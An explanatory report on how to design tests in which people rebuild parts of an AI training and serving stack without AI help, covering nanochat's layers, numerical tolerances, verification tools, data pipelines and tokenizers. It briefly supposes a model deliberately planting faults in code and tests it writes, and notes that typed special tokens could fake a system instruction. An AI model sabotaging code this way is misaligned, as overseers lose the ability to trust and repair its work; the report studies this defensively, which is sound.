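# Choosing which layers of an AI training and serving stack a human rebuild test should cover

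## What is a human rebuild test, and what does an AI stack consist of?

In a human rebuild test, people rebuild a chosen part of an AI system without AI help, and someone then checks whether the rebuilt part works. The aim is to find out whether people could still repair, change or recreate the system if they had no AI help or had reason not to trust it. This question has become more pressing as AI models write a growing share of the code behind their own successors.

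AI help has been unavailable at times, though so far only briefly. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute outage on 4 February 2026 that affected the company's chatbot Claude, the interface other software uses to reach it, and the coding tool Claude Code. An outage that short would not justify rebuilding anything. Distrust of a model would be harder to handle. If engineers suspected that a model was putting faults into the code it writes, they could not sensibly rely on the same model to find them, and the repair might take weeks.

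Asking engineers whether they understand their code is a poor substitute for a test. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper on software teams that depend on AI, illustrates why with a hypothetical engineer who built a payment service's retry logic three years ago. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework it; she reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. When customers start seeing duplicate charges, she quickly and confidently looks where the fault would have been in the old code. The example shows how an engineer's understanding could become outdated without her noticing, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that successfully verifying a result does not show that any human understands it.

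Someone who rebuilds a part has to make its design decisions again, and code is a poor record of the reasons for them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), an article on software assurance, says that most of those reasons are in people's heads. It also reports that Ford is trying to hire back senior engineers after losing critical knowledge when it replaced people with AI.

Engineers have always relied on things they could not build, and few AI researchers could write a compiler. One could raise this as an objection to a rebuild test. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) answers a similar objection about science by arguing that AI can take over a task without any human holding the understanding that it displaces. Its comparison is the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a computer check of more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians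 came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. Applied to software, this suggests a fairly modest standard, which is that each important part can be rebuilt by somebody, even if no one person can rebuild them all.

No AI laboratory appears to have published a rebuild test or similar drill, so we don't know whether laboratories meet even that standard. The public hints are anecdotal. *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the manager stopped because Claude is better at them, which removes a routine chance to see what an engineer can do alone. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) asks how he can manage work that he is forgetting how to do himself.

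The nearest proposal concerns chemical plants. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. It distinguishes real fallback, which staff have drilled and managers have watched, from fake fallback, which exists only in slide decks and risk registers. Its proposed measurements include the time staff need to reach safe manual control and their error rate without AI. Plant operators have the advantage that the ordinary controls and emergency shutdown keep working when the AI is off. They don't have to rebuild the system they are running, as people in a rebuild test would.

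*No AI Fridays* describes a looser practice among software teams. The chief executive of the web-software project htmx, who signs as lazilyevaluated, requires staff to switch off their AI assistants one day a week. Automated code reviewers may stay on, and there is no set task or pass mark. The practice may help staff keep their skills, but it would not show which skills they had already lost.

### One web page through a small stack

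The stack is all the software between raw data and a served model's answers, plus the vendor software it runs on. A layer is a part of the stack with its own job. Most large models are produced with nine such layers. *nanochat*, which Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025, is a small public example with nearly all of them in readable form. Its early version has 8,304 lines in 44 files, mostly in Python. It produces a simple chatbot in about four hours, for about $100, on one rented machine with eight GPUs, which are chips that do thousands of calculations at the same time.

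Given a web page about tides, the **data pipeline** extracts the text, drops menus and advertisements, and throws out duplicates and junk. nanochat skips nearly all of this work. When it was released, Willison (2025) noted in *nanochat* that it downloads about 24 gigabytes of text derived from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection.

The **tokenizer** then cuts the text into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. nanochat uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. NVIDIA's recipe for running nanochat uses a sample of about 2 billion characters and a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. Karpathy's instructions assume 4.8 characters per token, so a page of 4,800 characters becomes a list of about 1,000 numbers.

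The last job of the data pipeline is batching, in which a data loader packs documents into rows of 2,048 tokens. According to *Nanochat*, a guide generated from a 2026 version of the code, the loader repeatedly adds the largest document that still fits, then fills the remaining space with a cropped piece of another. This leaves no empty space but discards about 35% of the tokens, so the page about tides may lose its ending.

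The **model code** defines the calculation that turns these integers into predictions. Weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts, and the $100 model has about 561 million of them. Each token first selects a list of numbers. A series of similar blocks then transforms the lists: in each block an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small network processes every position separately. At the end, each token in the vocabulary has a probability of coming next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are:

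L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct next token)

Here N is the number of predictions and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A log in *Pretraining Thread*, a discussion among nanochat's users, shows a loss of 2.885 about two thirds of the way through a run. Since e^2.885 is about 18, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens at that point was roughly one in 18.

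All this arithmetic runs in **kernels**, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. nanochat contains few kernels of its own. It relies on PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, and on a ready-made attention kernel called Flash Attention 3 where the GPU supports it.

The **parallelism** layer divides the work among GPUs. In nanochat, each of the eight GPUs runs the whole model on its own 32 rows, which makes 32 × 2,048 × 8 = 524,288 tokens per step. PyTorch then works backwards through the calculation to compute the gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Each GPU processes different text and so gets different gradients, which the GPUs must average before the weights change. Operations like this, in which many GPUs combine or exchange data, are called collective communication.

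The **optimizer** turns gradients into new weights. The simplest rule is

w ← w − η × g

where w is a weight, g its gradient and η a small number called the learning rate. nanochat uses two more elaborate rules. AdamW scales each weight's step by running averages of its past gradients and of their squares. Muon, which handles the large matrices inside the blocks, keeps a running average of the gradients and then adjusts the whole matrix so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. One step takes about half a second. The run that HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, published had 21,400 steps, which comes to about 11.2 billion tokens in just under three hours. The page about tides affects one of those steps, or perhaps two.

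The **checkpoint system** periodically saves the weights and whatever else training needs to resume. Weights alone are not enough to restore a working model. After several attempts to repair his published model, HarleyCooper found that the tokenizer files no longer matched the weights. The model produced gibberish, and he could not find his original checkpoints.

The **evaluation harness** runs the model on tests and scores its answers. nanochat's main measure, CORE, combines 22 tasks. The $100 model scored 0.2219, against 0.2565 for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

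Last, the **inference engine** runs the finished model to answer requests. It produces one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stores the intermediate attention results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so it processes only the new token at each step.

The guide to the 2026 code gives rounded line counts for some of these parts, covering only the main files.

| Layer | What nanochat contains | Lines, roughly |
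|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Downloading (150) and packing (300) | 450 |
| Tokenizer | Training script and wrapper | no count |
| Model code | The transformer | 400 |
| Kernels | Code for 8-bit arithmetic; the kernels come from libraries | 150 |
| Parallelism | Set-up code, in a file with other utilities | under 200 |
| Optimizer | AdamW and Muon | 350 |
| Checkpoint system | Saving and loading | no count |
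| Evaluation harness | The CORE score only | 400 |
| Inference engine | Generation with a KV cache | 250 |

The longest file on the guide's list is the training loop, at about 500 lines. It calls most of the others in order, so it doesn't belong to any single layer. According to the guide, the whole repository has about 15,000 lines of Python, nearly twice the October 2025 total, so the table should not be compared with the earlier figure.

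### Beneath and around the nine layers

None of these files can run on a GPU without the vendor's software, which sits below PyTorch and consists of a driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU; a compiler, which translates kernels into the chip's instructions; a mathematics library; and a communication library. On NVIDIA hardware, the programming platform is CUDA, the library for matrix arithmetic is cuBLAS, and the one for collective communication is NCCL. Some of this software comes without its source code. nanochat's 150 lines for 8-bit arithmetic ultimately call cuBLAS to do the multiplication. The early repository also has a 2,004-line file that only lists the outside packages it needs and their versions. The count of 8,304 lines doesn't include the code inside those packages.

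Developers use more parts of the stack after the main training run, which engineers call pretraining. In post-training, they turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. They first train it on example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning environments contain the tasks, and can range from a list of sums to a simulated office computer. A grader may be a short program that compares two numbers, or another large model. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, usually while the inference engine is serving users.

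nanochat has the first two in miniature. Its report card shows reinforcement learning raising the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 4.6% to 7.6%. Its list of files contains no safety classifier.

A laboratory's stack is larger than nanochat's and also has to do more. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the parallelism layer has to split the model itself and survive machine failures during runs lasting weeks. The data pipeline starts from raw pages. The inference engine serves very many users at once, and the product software above it also affects what they experience. When Anthropic made "medium" the default effort setting in Claude Code, users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. General-purpose code is also longer. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, compares nanochat's 150 lines for 8-bit training with about 2,000 in a standard library that does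 the same job. nanochat also has few automatic tests, and Karpathy writes that he has not invested much in them.

Even so, nanochat is the closest thing on record to a passed rebuild test, although nobody set it up as one. Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It* quotes Karpathy's statement that the code was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)", because AI coding agents had not helped. A strict test would also have switched off autocomplete. Karpathy is also unusually experienced, so nanochat is weak evidence of what an ordinary team could rebuild.

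Karpathy later judged that coding agents began to work in December 2025, in remarks that Willison (2026) reprinted. In March 2026 Claude worked on nanochat by itself for about two days, and its changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round cut it to 1.65. Anyone who memorised the October code would now find mechanisms in nanochat that came from an AI's experiments.

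A laboratory that wants to run a rebuild test must therefore make three choices. The first is where to divide the stack, so that people can rebuild and check one part without the rest. The second is which parts to include, since a fault in a safety classifier and a fault in a download script have different consequences. The third is how far down to go, since every layer in the table depends on more software beneath it, which in turn runs on a chip.

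## What makes a part of the stack testable on its own?

People can rebuild one part of the stack and check it separately only if four conditions hold. The part needs a written interface that states exactly what the part takes in and what it must put out. Testers need a reference implementation, which is a trusted and usually slower version whose outputs they can compare with the new ones. They need a pass mark, chosen before the test, for how closely the outputs must match. They also need a way to run the part without rebuilding everything around it.

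A simple optimizer that follows the rule w ← w − η × g meets all four more easily than most parts do. Its inputs are weights, gradients and a learning rate, and its output is a set of new weights. A few lines of slow, high-precision code can serve as the reference, and the optimizer's output should match the reference output to within rounding error. A file of saved gradients can replace the model and the GPUs that would normally produce them.

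### Where to divide the software

The classic advice on dividing software comes from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). Its example is a program that reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module: input, rotation, sorting, and output. All these modules depend on how the program stores the text, so if someone decides to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory, every module has to change.

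Parnas preferred to put storage in its own module, which the other modules call to get a character by line, word and position. Only the storage module depends on the storage format. Under this principle, which he called information hiding, each module hides a design decision from the others. He also thought of a module as a "responsibility assignment", a piece of work that can be given to somebody, and people running a rebuild test need to assign work in such pieces.

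The nine layers follow a page of text through training and into use, so they are fairly close to the flowchart that Parnas warned against. Some of them still hide a design decision from the others. For example, nanochat's data loader packs documents into rows, and the model code receives rows of 2,048 tokens however they were packed. But the tokenizer, the weights and the inference engine all depend on the same vocabulary, which is why HarleyCooper's model produced gibberish once its tokenizer files no longer matched its weights. A test of any of those layers has to state the vocabulary in the interface and keep it fixed.

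An interface can also specify too much. Parnas admitted that his own interface for the rotation module had a design error, because it specified the order in which the rotations came out. The rest of the program didn't need that order, and requiring it ruled out a version that produced the rotations already alphabetised. In a rebuild test, every needless detail in the interface also removes a decision that the people taking the test should have made themselves.

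### Does changing anything change everything?

This advice is harder to follow in machine learning. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that engineers cannot easily enforce strict boundaries because they use machine learning precisely where they can't write down the behaviour they want. Their principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input shift, retraining may change the weight that the model gives to every other input. They apply the principle to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection too. A model trained on a badly calibrated signal has also adapted to the error, so its predictions may get worse when someone upstream quietly fixes the signal.

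This is right about trained models, but it doesn't apply to most of the code that produces them. Nobody can predict which weights a rebuilt data pipeline will lead to, but people can say which text it should extract from a given page. If testers freeze the input and compare the part's immediate output, the rest of the system can't affect the result. Sculley and colleagues themselves recommend something similar, keeping a frozen copy of an unstable signal until someone has vetted the new version.

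The objection still holds when the part is a trained model, such as a safety classifier, because nobody has fully specified what it should do. It also applies to what Sculley and colleagues call "pipeline jungles", data preparation code that has accumulated many scrapes, joins and sampling steps over time. Engineers often have to test such code from end to end because it has no clean internal interface.

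The best evidence that people can check parts of a training stack separately comes from *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon. It describes a system that compares each stage of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The reference may be a file from the model's official release, a framework's published settings, a result worked out from a formula, an independent recomputation, or the state that a run saved earlier. Across three training frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks on single parts were the first to catch 29 of those 32. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed whole-run checks for stable training.

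These figures cover only the problems that Plumbline found, and Amazon's engineers were checking existing software rather than a rebuild. Still, the figures suggest that testing the finished model can't replace testing its parts. Final scores are also noisy. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which identical training runs with the same random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points.

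Plumbline gave no verdict on the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the five models, because the software versions that Amazon tested had no independent implementation of that model to use as a reference.

To run a part alone, testers need to replace the parts around it. Saved inputs are enough for many parts, but a part that exchanges data with other GPUs also needs replies. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) describes RankLens, which records the communication in a real distributed run, optionally including the data, and replays it so that engineers can study the run on one GPU. However, if the rebuilt part sends something wrong, the recorded replies stay the same, whereas real GPUs would have spread the error.

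### Exact checks and tolerances

Testers can require an exact match when an output has only one right value. For example, a tokenizer must turn a given text into one particular list of integers, and a program that saves a weight to disk and loads it again must get the same value back. Testers usually can't require an exact match for sums of fractional numbers, because computers round them.

Much of the arithmetic in training uses bfloat16, a number format that keeps only 8 significant bits. Between 256 and 512, its numbers are 2 apart: 256, 258, 260 and so on. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is not available. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, in this case 256. Therefore:

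(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Two programs can add the same three numbers correctly but in different orders, and get answers that differ by almost 1%. GPUs often keep running sums in a more precise format, which shrinks such differences without removing them. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on how the program divides the work. A correct rebuilt kernel will therefore rarely match the old one in every bit, so testers have to allow a tolerance.

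If the test's designers set the numerical tolerance too tight, correct work fails, and if they set it too loose, faults pass. A single tolerance won't work for the whole stack. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, but the same difference in a loss could indicate a serious bug.

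Wen and colleagues base their tolerance on measured noise. For each group of weights, they measure how much the gradients differ between two runs of the same recipe, and how much the reference's gradients change when it runs in bfloat16 instead of a 32-bit format. A part fails if its error is more than four times the larger of these two measurements. This limit leaves little room on either side. The error reached at most 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and was at least 4.35 times the noise in steps that failed because of a known defect.

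Rounding can also be the fault. In one of Amazon's tests, the AdamW optimizer used a learning rate of 0.000005 to update weights stored in bfloat16. Of the sampled weights that should have changed, 92% did not, although the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by 0.000005 rounds back to its original value, just as 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A test that allowed any error smaller than one rounding step would have passed this optimizer even though it barely trained the model.

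Another approach is to remove harmless differences before comparing runs. OpGuard, which ByteDance uses to debug its training runs, fixes the random seeds, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their sums. It then compares two runs bit for bit, and the first mismatch is strong evidence of a fault. This works even between some different training frameworks. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these controls with a tolerance, the system exactly located 10 of 20 production bugs at a tolerance of 0.00001 and 7 at 0.001.

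Exact checks can catch faults nobody was looking for. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks, which compare short fingerprints of data that should be identical. The developers added them to catch defective GPUs, but the checks also exposed logical bugs in the distributed training code.

To match the reference bit for bit in a rebuild test, though, the rebuilt part would have to add its numbers in the same order. The interface would then have to specify that order, much as Parnas's interface specified the order of the rotations. A tolerance is usually better for numerical parts. Testers can still require the rebuilt part to give identical results when they run it twice on the same inputs with these settings fixed. If the results differ, they probably depend on the timing of operations that should have waited for each other.

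### How TTrace separates rounding from bugs

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set tolerances for the code that spreads training over many GPUs. One of its examples is a real bug in the embedding table, which gives each token its initial list of numbers. When the program split this table among GPUs, it selected the wrong entries for some tokens. Nothing crashed, and the loss took about 4,000 steps to differ by 3% from that of a correct run.

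TTrace can find this bug in one training step. It compares the distributed program with a reference that runs on a single GPU, where programmers are less likely to make mistakes. It compares the two programs' tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a layer's output or a gradient.

1. TTrace runs the reference twice. In the second run it changes the inputs at random by about the size of one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding, and gives a threshold for each tensor.
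2. The user writes short annotations that state how the distributed program splits each tensor among GPUs.
3. TTrace runs the reference and the distributed program for one step, with the same weights and data, and records the intermediate tensors.
4. It joins the pieces from different GPUs into full tensors, and reports any gaps, overlaps or conflicting copies. It then computes the relative error ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the reference tensor, B is the distributed one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An error above the threshold counts as a suspected bug.
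5. To find the source, it repeats the comparison but overwrites the inputs of every module, in both programs, with identical tensors. An error can then no longer spread from one module to the next, so the faulty module stands out.

The last step, in effect, tests each module separately without taking the program apart. It could be convenient for testing one rebuilt module inside a stack that otherwise still works.

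The thresholds depend on Jiang and colleagues' assumption that each layer is smooth, meaning that a small change in its input changes its output by at most about as much. Then the expected relative error after L layers is roughly proportional to L × ε, where ε is the relative size of one rounding error. For the gradients of layer l, their bound is proportional to C^(L+1−l) × ε, where C is a constant close to 1. For the first of 128 layers, C = 1.01 multiplies ε by about 3.6, but C = 1.1 would multiply it by about 200,000 and make the bound useless.

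Jiang and colleagues proved that transformer layers are very likely to be smooth when their weights have their random starting values. They relied on measurements for the rest. In models of up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed near ε, while the two bugs they plotted caused errors of around 100ε. The method also worked when the matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers.

The researchers tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, an NVIDIA training framework that several companies have adapted, and on TransformerEngine, NVIDIA's companion library. TTrace detected 14 silent bugs, of which 11 were old ones the researchers had collected and reproduced and three were new. NVIDIA confirmed all three new bugs and had fixed two by the time the paper appeared. Eight of the 14 were wrong computations, such as a loss scaled by the wrong factor. Four were communications in the wrong order or among the wrong GPUs,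 and two were missing communications. One of the new bugs, for example, left certain normalization weights out of sync across GPUs.

For the embedding bug, TTrace took 54 seconds, while training until the loss curves differed by 3% took 6 hours and 40 minutes. Users had to change fewer than ten lines of code, besides writing the annotations.

TTrace supports only those two NVIDIA packages, and the reference has to fit on one device, which rules out the largest models unless testers shrink them or move some of the work to ordinary memory. TTrace also can't guarantee that a framework is correct, since a different model or configuration may use code that the comparison never ran. It matches modules by name, so if people rebuilt a layer with a different internal structure, it would have nothing to compare unless the interface specified which modules to create.

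ByteDance's engineers later tried TTrace on their 20 production bugs, and it flagged 11. Only four of the 20 could run on a single GPU, so Zhou and colleagues supplied a reference on several GPUs for the rest. TTrace missed very small corruptions and intermittent timing faults. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but their explanation, that an error smaller than the threshold looks the same as rounding, is convincing. A part can therefore pass a tolerance check and still contain small faults, some of which may grow over thousands of steps.

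### No check catches every silent fault

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that silent faults have no universal criterion of correctness, because the right result depends on what a function is for, what data it receives and how the program uses it. The paper lists nine types of silent fault, including wrong outputs, slow performance and errors in saving and reloading. Only wrong gradients have a fully general check. Three other types, in which results differ between hardware or execution modes, have a partial check that detects numerical differences.

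The tool TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. About three quarters had been there for more than three years. A popular automatic check, which compares CPU and GPU results, would have missed 96% of them.

A rebuild test only has to check one part with a written purpose, which is much less demanding than finding every fault in a large library with one tool. Zhang and colleagues' TransFuzz uses a language model to extract a check from an old bug report and adapt it to a similar function. Test designers could do the same by hand with the part's own bug history.

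A pass covers only the properties and inputs that someone chose to test. A rebuilt part could match every reference output and still be ten times too slow or fail on rare data. One bug at ByteDance corrupted a few rows of an embedding table, and only for unusual combinations of tokens. It caused a visible problem after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days on it before they used OpGuard. The bug had been in a PyTorch kernel for seven years, so a reference built on the same kernel could have had it too.

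Testers can at least confirm that their checks work. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Wen and colleagues insert that fault into a copy of the data. They accept a pass on the original data only if the check catches the fault in the copy.

### How much to rebuild, and what people may keep

Testers can ask people to rebuild a whole inference engine or just one operation inside it. A large part leaves more design decisions open, so a pass proves more, but the work takes longer and a failure is harder to explain. A small part is quick to build and grade, but someone given the formula for one normalization step mostly proves that they can program a formula. Testing small parts separately also leaves more of the connections between them untested.

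A tester can assign a large part of the stack as one task and still compare results at many points inside it. Zhou and colleagues considered whole layers too coarse for locating faults and temporary storage too fine, because compilers create and remove it freely. They chose values that every faithful version of the model must produce, such as the output of an attention block. When they used only 40 hand-placed points, they could pinpoint 2 of their 20 bugs. However, the interface must list the comparison points, which reveals some of the design.

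What people may keep from the old system matters as much as the size of the part.

| What people keep | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| The interface only | They can design the part and build it |
| A full specification, with formulas and algorithms | They can build a design that somebody else worked out |
| The specification and the old tests | They can also meet requirements that earlier engineers discovered |
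| All of these and the reference outputs | They can work towards a known answer |

Old tests often record past failures, so people who can read them don't have to anticipate problems like an empty document or a crash halfway through saving a file. Without those tests, the rebuild test measures foresight as well as programming, and more people will fail.

Reference outputs help even more, because people can compare, revise and try again. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), an AI agent works without human involvement. It runs a trusted "golden reference" once, saves the results at chosen points, and rewrites its own training framework until its results match the saved ones bit for bit. The agent then makes the framework faster, and at that stage it only has to keep training quality equal. People with the same saved results could reach a match by trial and error, without understanding every choice they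 made. Testers can reduce this problem by giving out some outputs for practice and marking the work on unseen inputs.

The laboratory should also ask where its recorded outputs and tests came from. If it is preparing for a time when it no longer trusts its AI-written code, outputs recorded from that code may contain the fault it is worried about, and a correct rebuild would then fail because it didn't match them. Tests written by the same AI could miss the same fault. A formula, an independent implementation or a version of the code that predates the suspicion would be a safer reference.

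Beyond that, people should probably keep whatever they would have in the emergency the laboratory is preparing for. If the laboratory's specifications would survive, taking them away would mainly test memory.

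## How would one test a rebuilt data pipeline, tokenizer, checkpoint system or evaluation harness?

These four layers mostly select, relabel, store and count data. They do little of the lengthy floating-point arithmetic that makes tolerances necessary, so testers can usually require a rebuilt layer's output to match a reference exactly. Engineers already run similar checks on existing code, and testers could adapt them to rebuilt code roughly as follows.

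| Layer | What the team receives | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Raw pages, filtering rules, source proportions, tokenizer, row length, random-number algorithm and seed | Produce the training batches | The same documents kept, and the same batches in the same order |
| Tokenizer | Merge list, special tokens, text-splitting rules, Unicode version | Encode a corpus of difficult text | The same token numbers for every string |
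| Checkpoint system | A working training program without its saving and loading code | Stop a run and resume it | The same restored state and the same next steps as an uninterrupted run |
| Evaluation harness | Questions, prompt format, scoring rules, access to a model | Score recorded answers, then run the model live | Identical prompts and scores on the recordings, and a live average within sampling error |

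### Data pipeline

A full-scale data pipeline filters pages, removes duplicates, mixes sources such as web text and code in set proportions, and shuffles the documents before batching them. For the task set, testers could freeze a sample of perhaps 100,000 raw pages and add some awkward ones, such as an empty page, an article that appears at two addresses, or a page that repeats one word ten thousand times.

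Testers can compare hashes instead of the full output, with one hash for the list of kept documents and one for each batch. If batch 412 is the first with a different hash, they know where to start looking. A single hash of the whole output would show only that the outputs differ.

Two pipelines with the same seed can still order the data differently. *Paloma* (2023) points out that they must also share a tokenizer and a maximum row length to pack the documents into the same rows. They need the same random-number algorithm too. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model whose training outsiders can replay step by step, notes that different chips' standard generators draw different numbers from the same seed. Its pipeline shuffles each source using a seed that depends on the source's name. It converts the name to a number with SHA-256, a standard hash function,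 because Python's built-in hash of text changes from one process to the next. A team that used the built-in hash might get consistent results until it restarted the program, so testers should restart it between runs.

Timing can also change the order of items. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes a data loader whose worker threads put finished items into one shared queue, so the order depended on which worker finished first, even with fixed seeds. The developers gave each worker its own queue and read from the queues in a fixed rotation. Testers can look for this fault by slowing one worker down.

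A team could pass an exact comparison by reproducing a fault in the old pipeline. While training the language models in *Gaperon* (2025), the developers noticed that the loss was about 0.3 lower than they expected. The pipeline repeated some documents on purpose, but it wrote the copies one after another, and the loader shuffled only whole files. The model could easily predict a document it had just seen, so the fault silently made training look better than it was.

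*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem. The pipeline sorted samples by a hash of their tokens, which made the order reproducible but mixed the data badly. Identical samples have identical hashes, so duplicates landed at the same position in every section of the data and caused two spikes in the loss near the start of training.

Testers should therefore also check directly that each document appears the intended number of times and that its copies are no closer together than a random shuffle would put them. These checks don't require the old pipeline's random draws, so a team can design its own shuffle.

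Quality filters are hard to compare exactly when they are trained models. The model scores each page, and the pipeline keeps the pages above a threshold. Rounding affects the score and, as Donaghy and colleagues explain, can differ from one chip to another. A page might score 0.5000001 on one machine and 0.4999999 on another, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the first machine keeps it. If the pipeline joins documents end to end before cutting them into rows, the extra page shifts every later row and changes almost every later hash.

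Testers can avoid this by testing the filter separately. They give the team the filter's weights and check that its scores match the reference within a tolerance. They require the same decision on every page except those whose scores are within that tolerance of the threshold. For the later stages, they supply the reference's list of kept pages and go back to comparing exact hashes. If the team must also train the filter, its scores can't be specified exactly, so testers could retrain the original filter several times, measure how often the versions disagree, and allow the rebuilt filter about the same rate of disagreement.

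Post-training data needs its own check because the pipeline must format conversations and mark which tokens the model should learn to produce. Wen and colleagues found 12 problems of this kind, 11 of them silent. In one, the code didn't mark the end-of-reply token for GLM-5.3-Flash to learn, so training never taught the model when to stop. Their check requires the tokens and markings in every row to match a reference built from the model's official format.

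Formatting errors can matter more than arithmetic errors. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) trained a model with four implementations that shared no training code. Fixing two arithmetic faults changed the loss on unseen text by only 0.0003. The most consequential fault was formatting the training text in a generic chat layout instead of the one the base model had learned.

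A pass shows that the team can follow the selection rules, but the rules may be bad. In *No Second Run* (2026), AI agents traced three strange patterns in a model's answers to three defects in its data pipeline. One defect was that files with sensitive information and repetitive configuration text had entered the training data. A rebuilt pipeline that matched the old output would have let the same files in. This matters for safety as well as quality, because people may rely on the pipeline to keep dangerous material out.

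### Tokenizer

Byte-pair encoding has two phases, and a test can cover either or both. In the first phase, a program learns a list of merges from sample text. Suppose the sample consists of "tide" five times, "tin" four times and "side" three times.

1. The letters t and i are neighbours nine times, more often than any other pair, so the program creates the token "ti".
2. The most common pair is now d and e, with eight occurrences, so it creates "de".
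3. Next, "ti" and "de" are neighbours five times, which gives "tide".
4. Then "ti" and "n" are neighbours four times, which gives "tin".

The fifth merge is a tie because the pairs s + i and i + "de" in "side" each occur three times. Two correct programs could choose differently and end up with different vocabularies, so the interface has to define how to break ties.

In the second phase, the program encodes new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. The word "tides" goes from t, i, d, e, s to "ti", d, e, s, then to "ti", "de", s, and finally to "tide", s. If single bytes are numbered 0 to 255 and merged tokens are numbered from 256, the result is 258, 115. An existing model's weights work only with that model's token numbers, so a test of this phase should supply the model's merge list.

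Merging is the last of several steps. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the program first recognises special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a conversation. It may then normalise characters, for example by combining a letter and a separate accent into one character. Next, it splits the text into words, numbers, punctuation and spaces, and merges happen only within these pieces.

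Ordinary text is a poor test of these steps. Zhang and Cao compared the fast tokenizer program Gigatoken with a reference program on 3.8 billion web documents, using 11 different tokenizers. The results differed in 558 of 41.8 billion encodings, or about one in 75 million. Zhang and Cao examined 554 of these differences and traced each to a rare character that the programs treated differently because they followed different versions of Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. A test on a million web pages would probably have missed the fault.

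The corpus should therefore contain rare scripts, recently added characters, accents encoded as separate characters, long numbers and mixed runs of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Testers can also borrow from the software in *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), which runs 16 basic checks on a tokenizer, including whether it can represent every byte and whether some input can produce each entry in its vocabulary. Zhang and Cao showed that their difficult strings worked as a test. Their program got 2,115 of 100,000 strings wrong when they removed a normalisation check, whereas the complete program got all of its difficult strings right.

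Special tokens need their own test cases because the same characters can have two correct encodings. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a model that sometimes produced a special token in the wrong place. When the server later re-encoded the conversation, it encoded that token's text as several ordinary tokens. The interface has to specify when text that looks like a special token should be encoded as one, because a user who could create real special tokens by typing them could fake a system instruction.

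A tokenizer can also fail where two pieces of text meet. Some programs save time by keeping the tokens of an earlier request and encoding only the new text. If the old text ends in "pipe" and the new text starts with "line", the correct tokens for "pipeline" may differ from those for "pipe" followed by "line". Zhang and Cao found that one such program, fastokens, returned wrong token IDs for 78 of 279 requests. Wrong IDs can still decode to readable text, so the fault is easy to miss.

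#### Decoding and encoding again

A correct tokenizer can fail a test that turns token numbers into text, encodes the text again, and requires the original numbers. In the example, a model may produce token 256 ("ti") and then token 257 ("de"), which together decode to "tide", but the tokenizer encodes "tide" as the single token 258.

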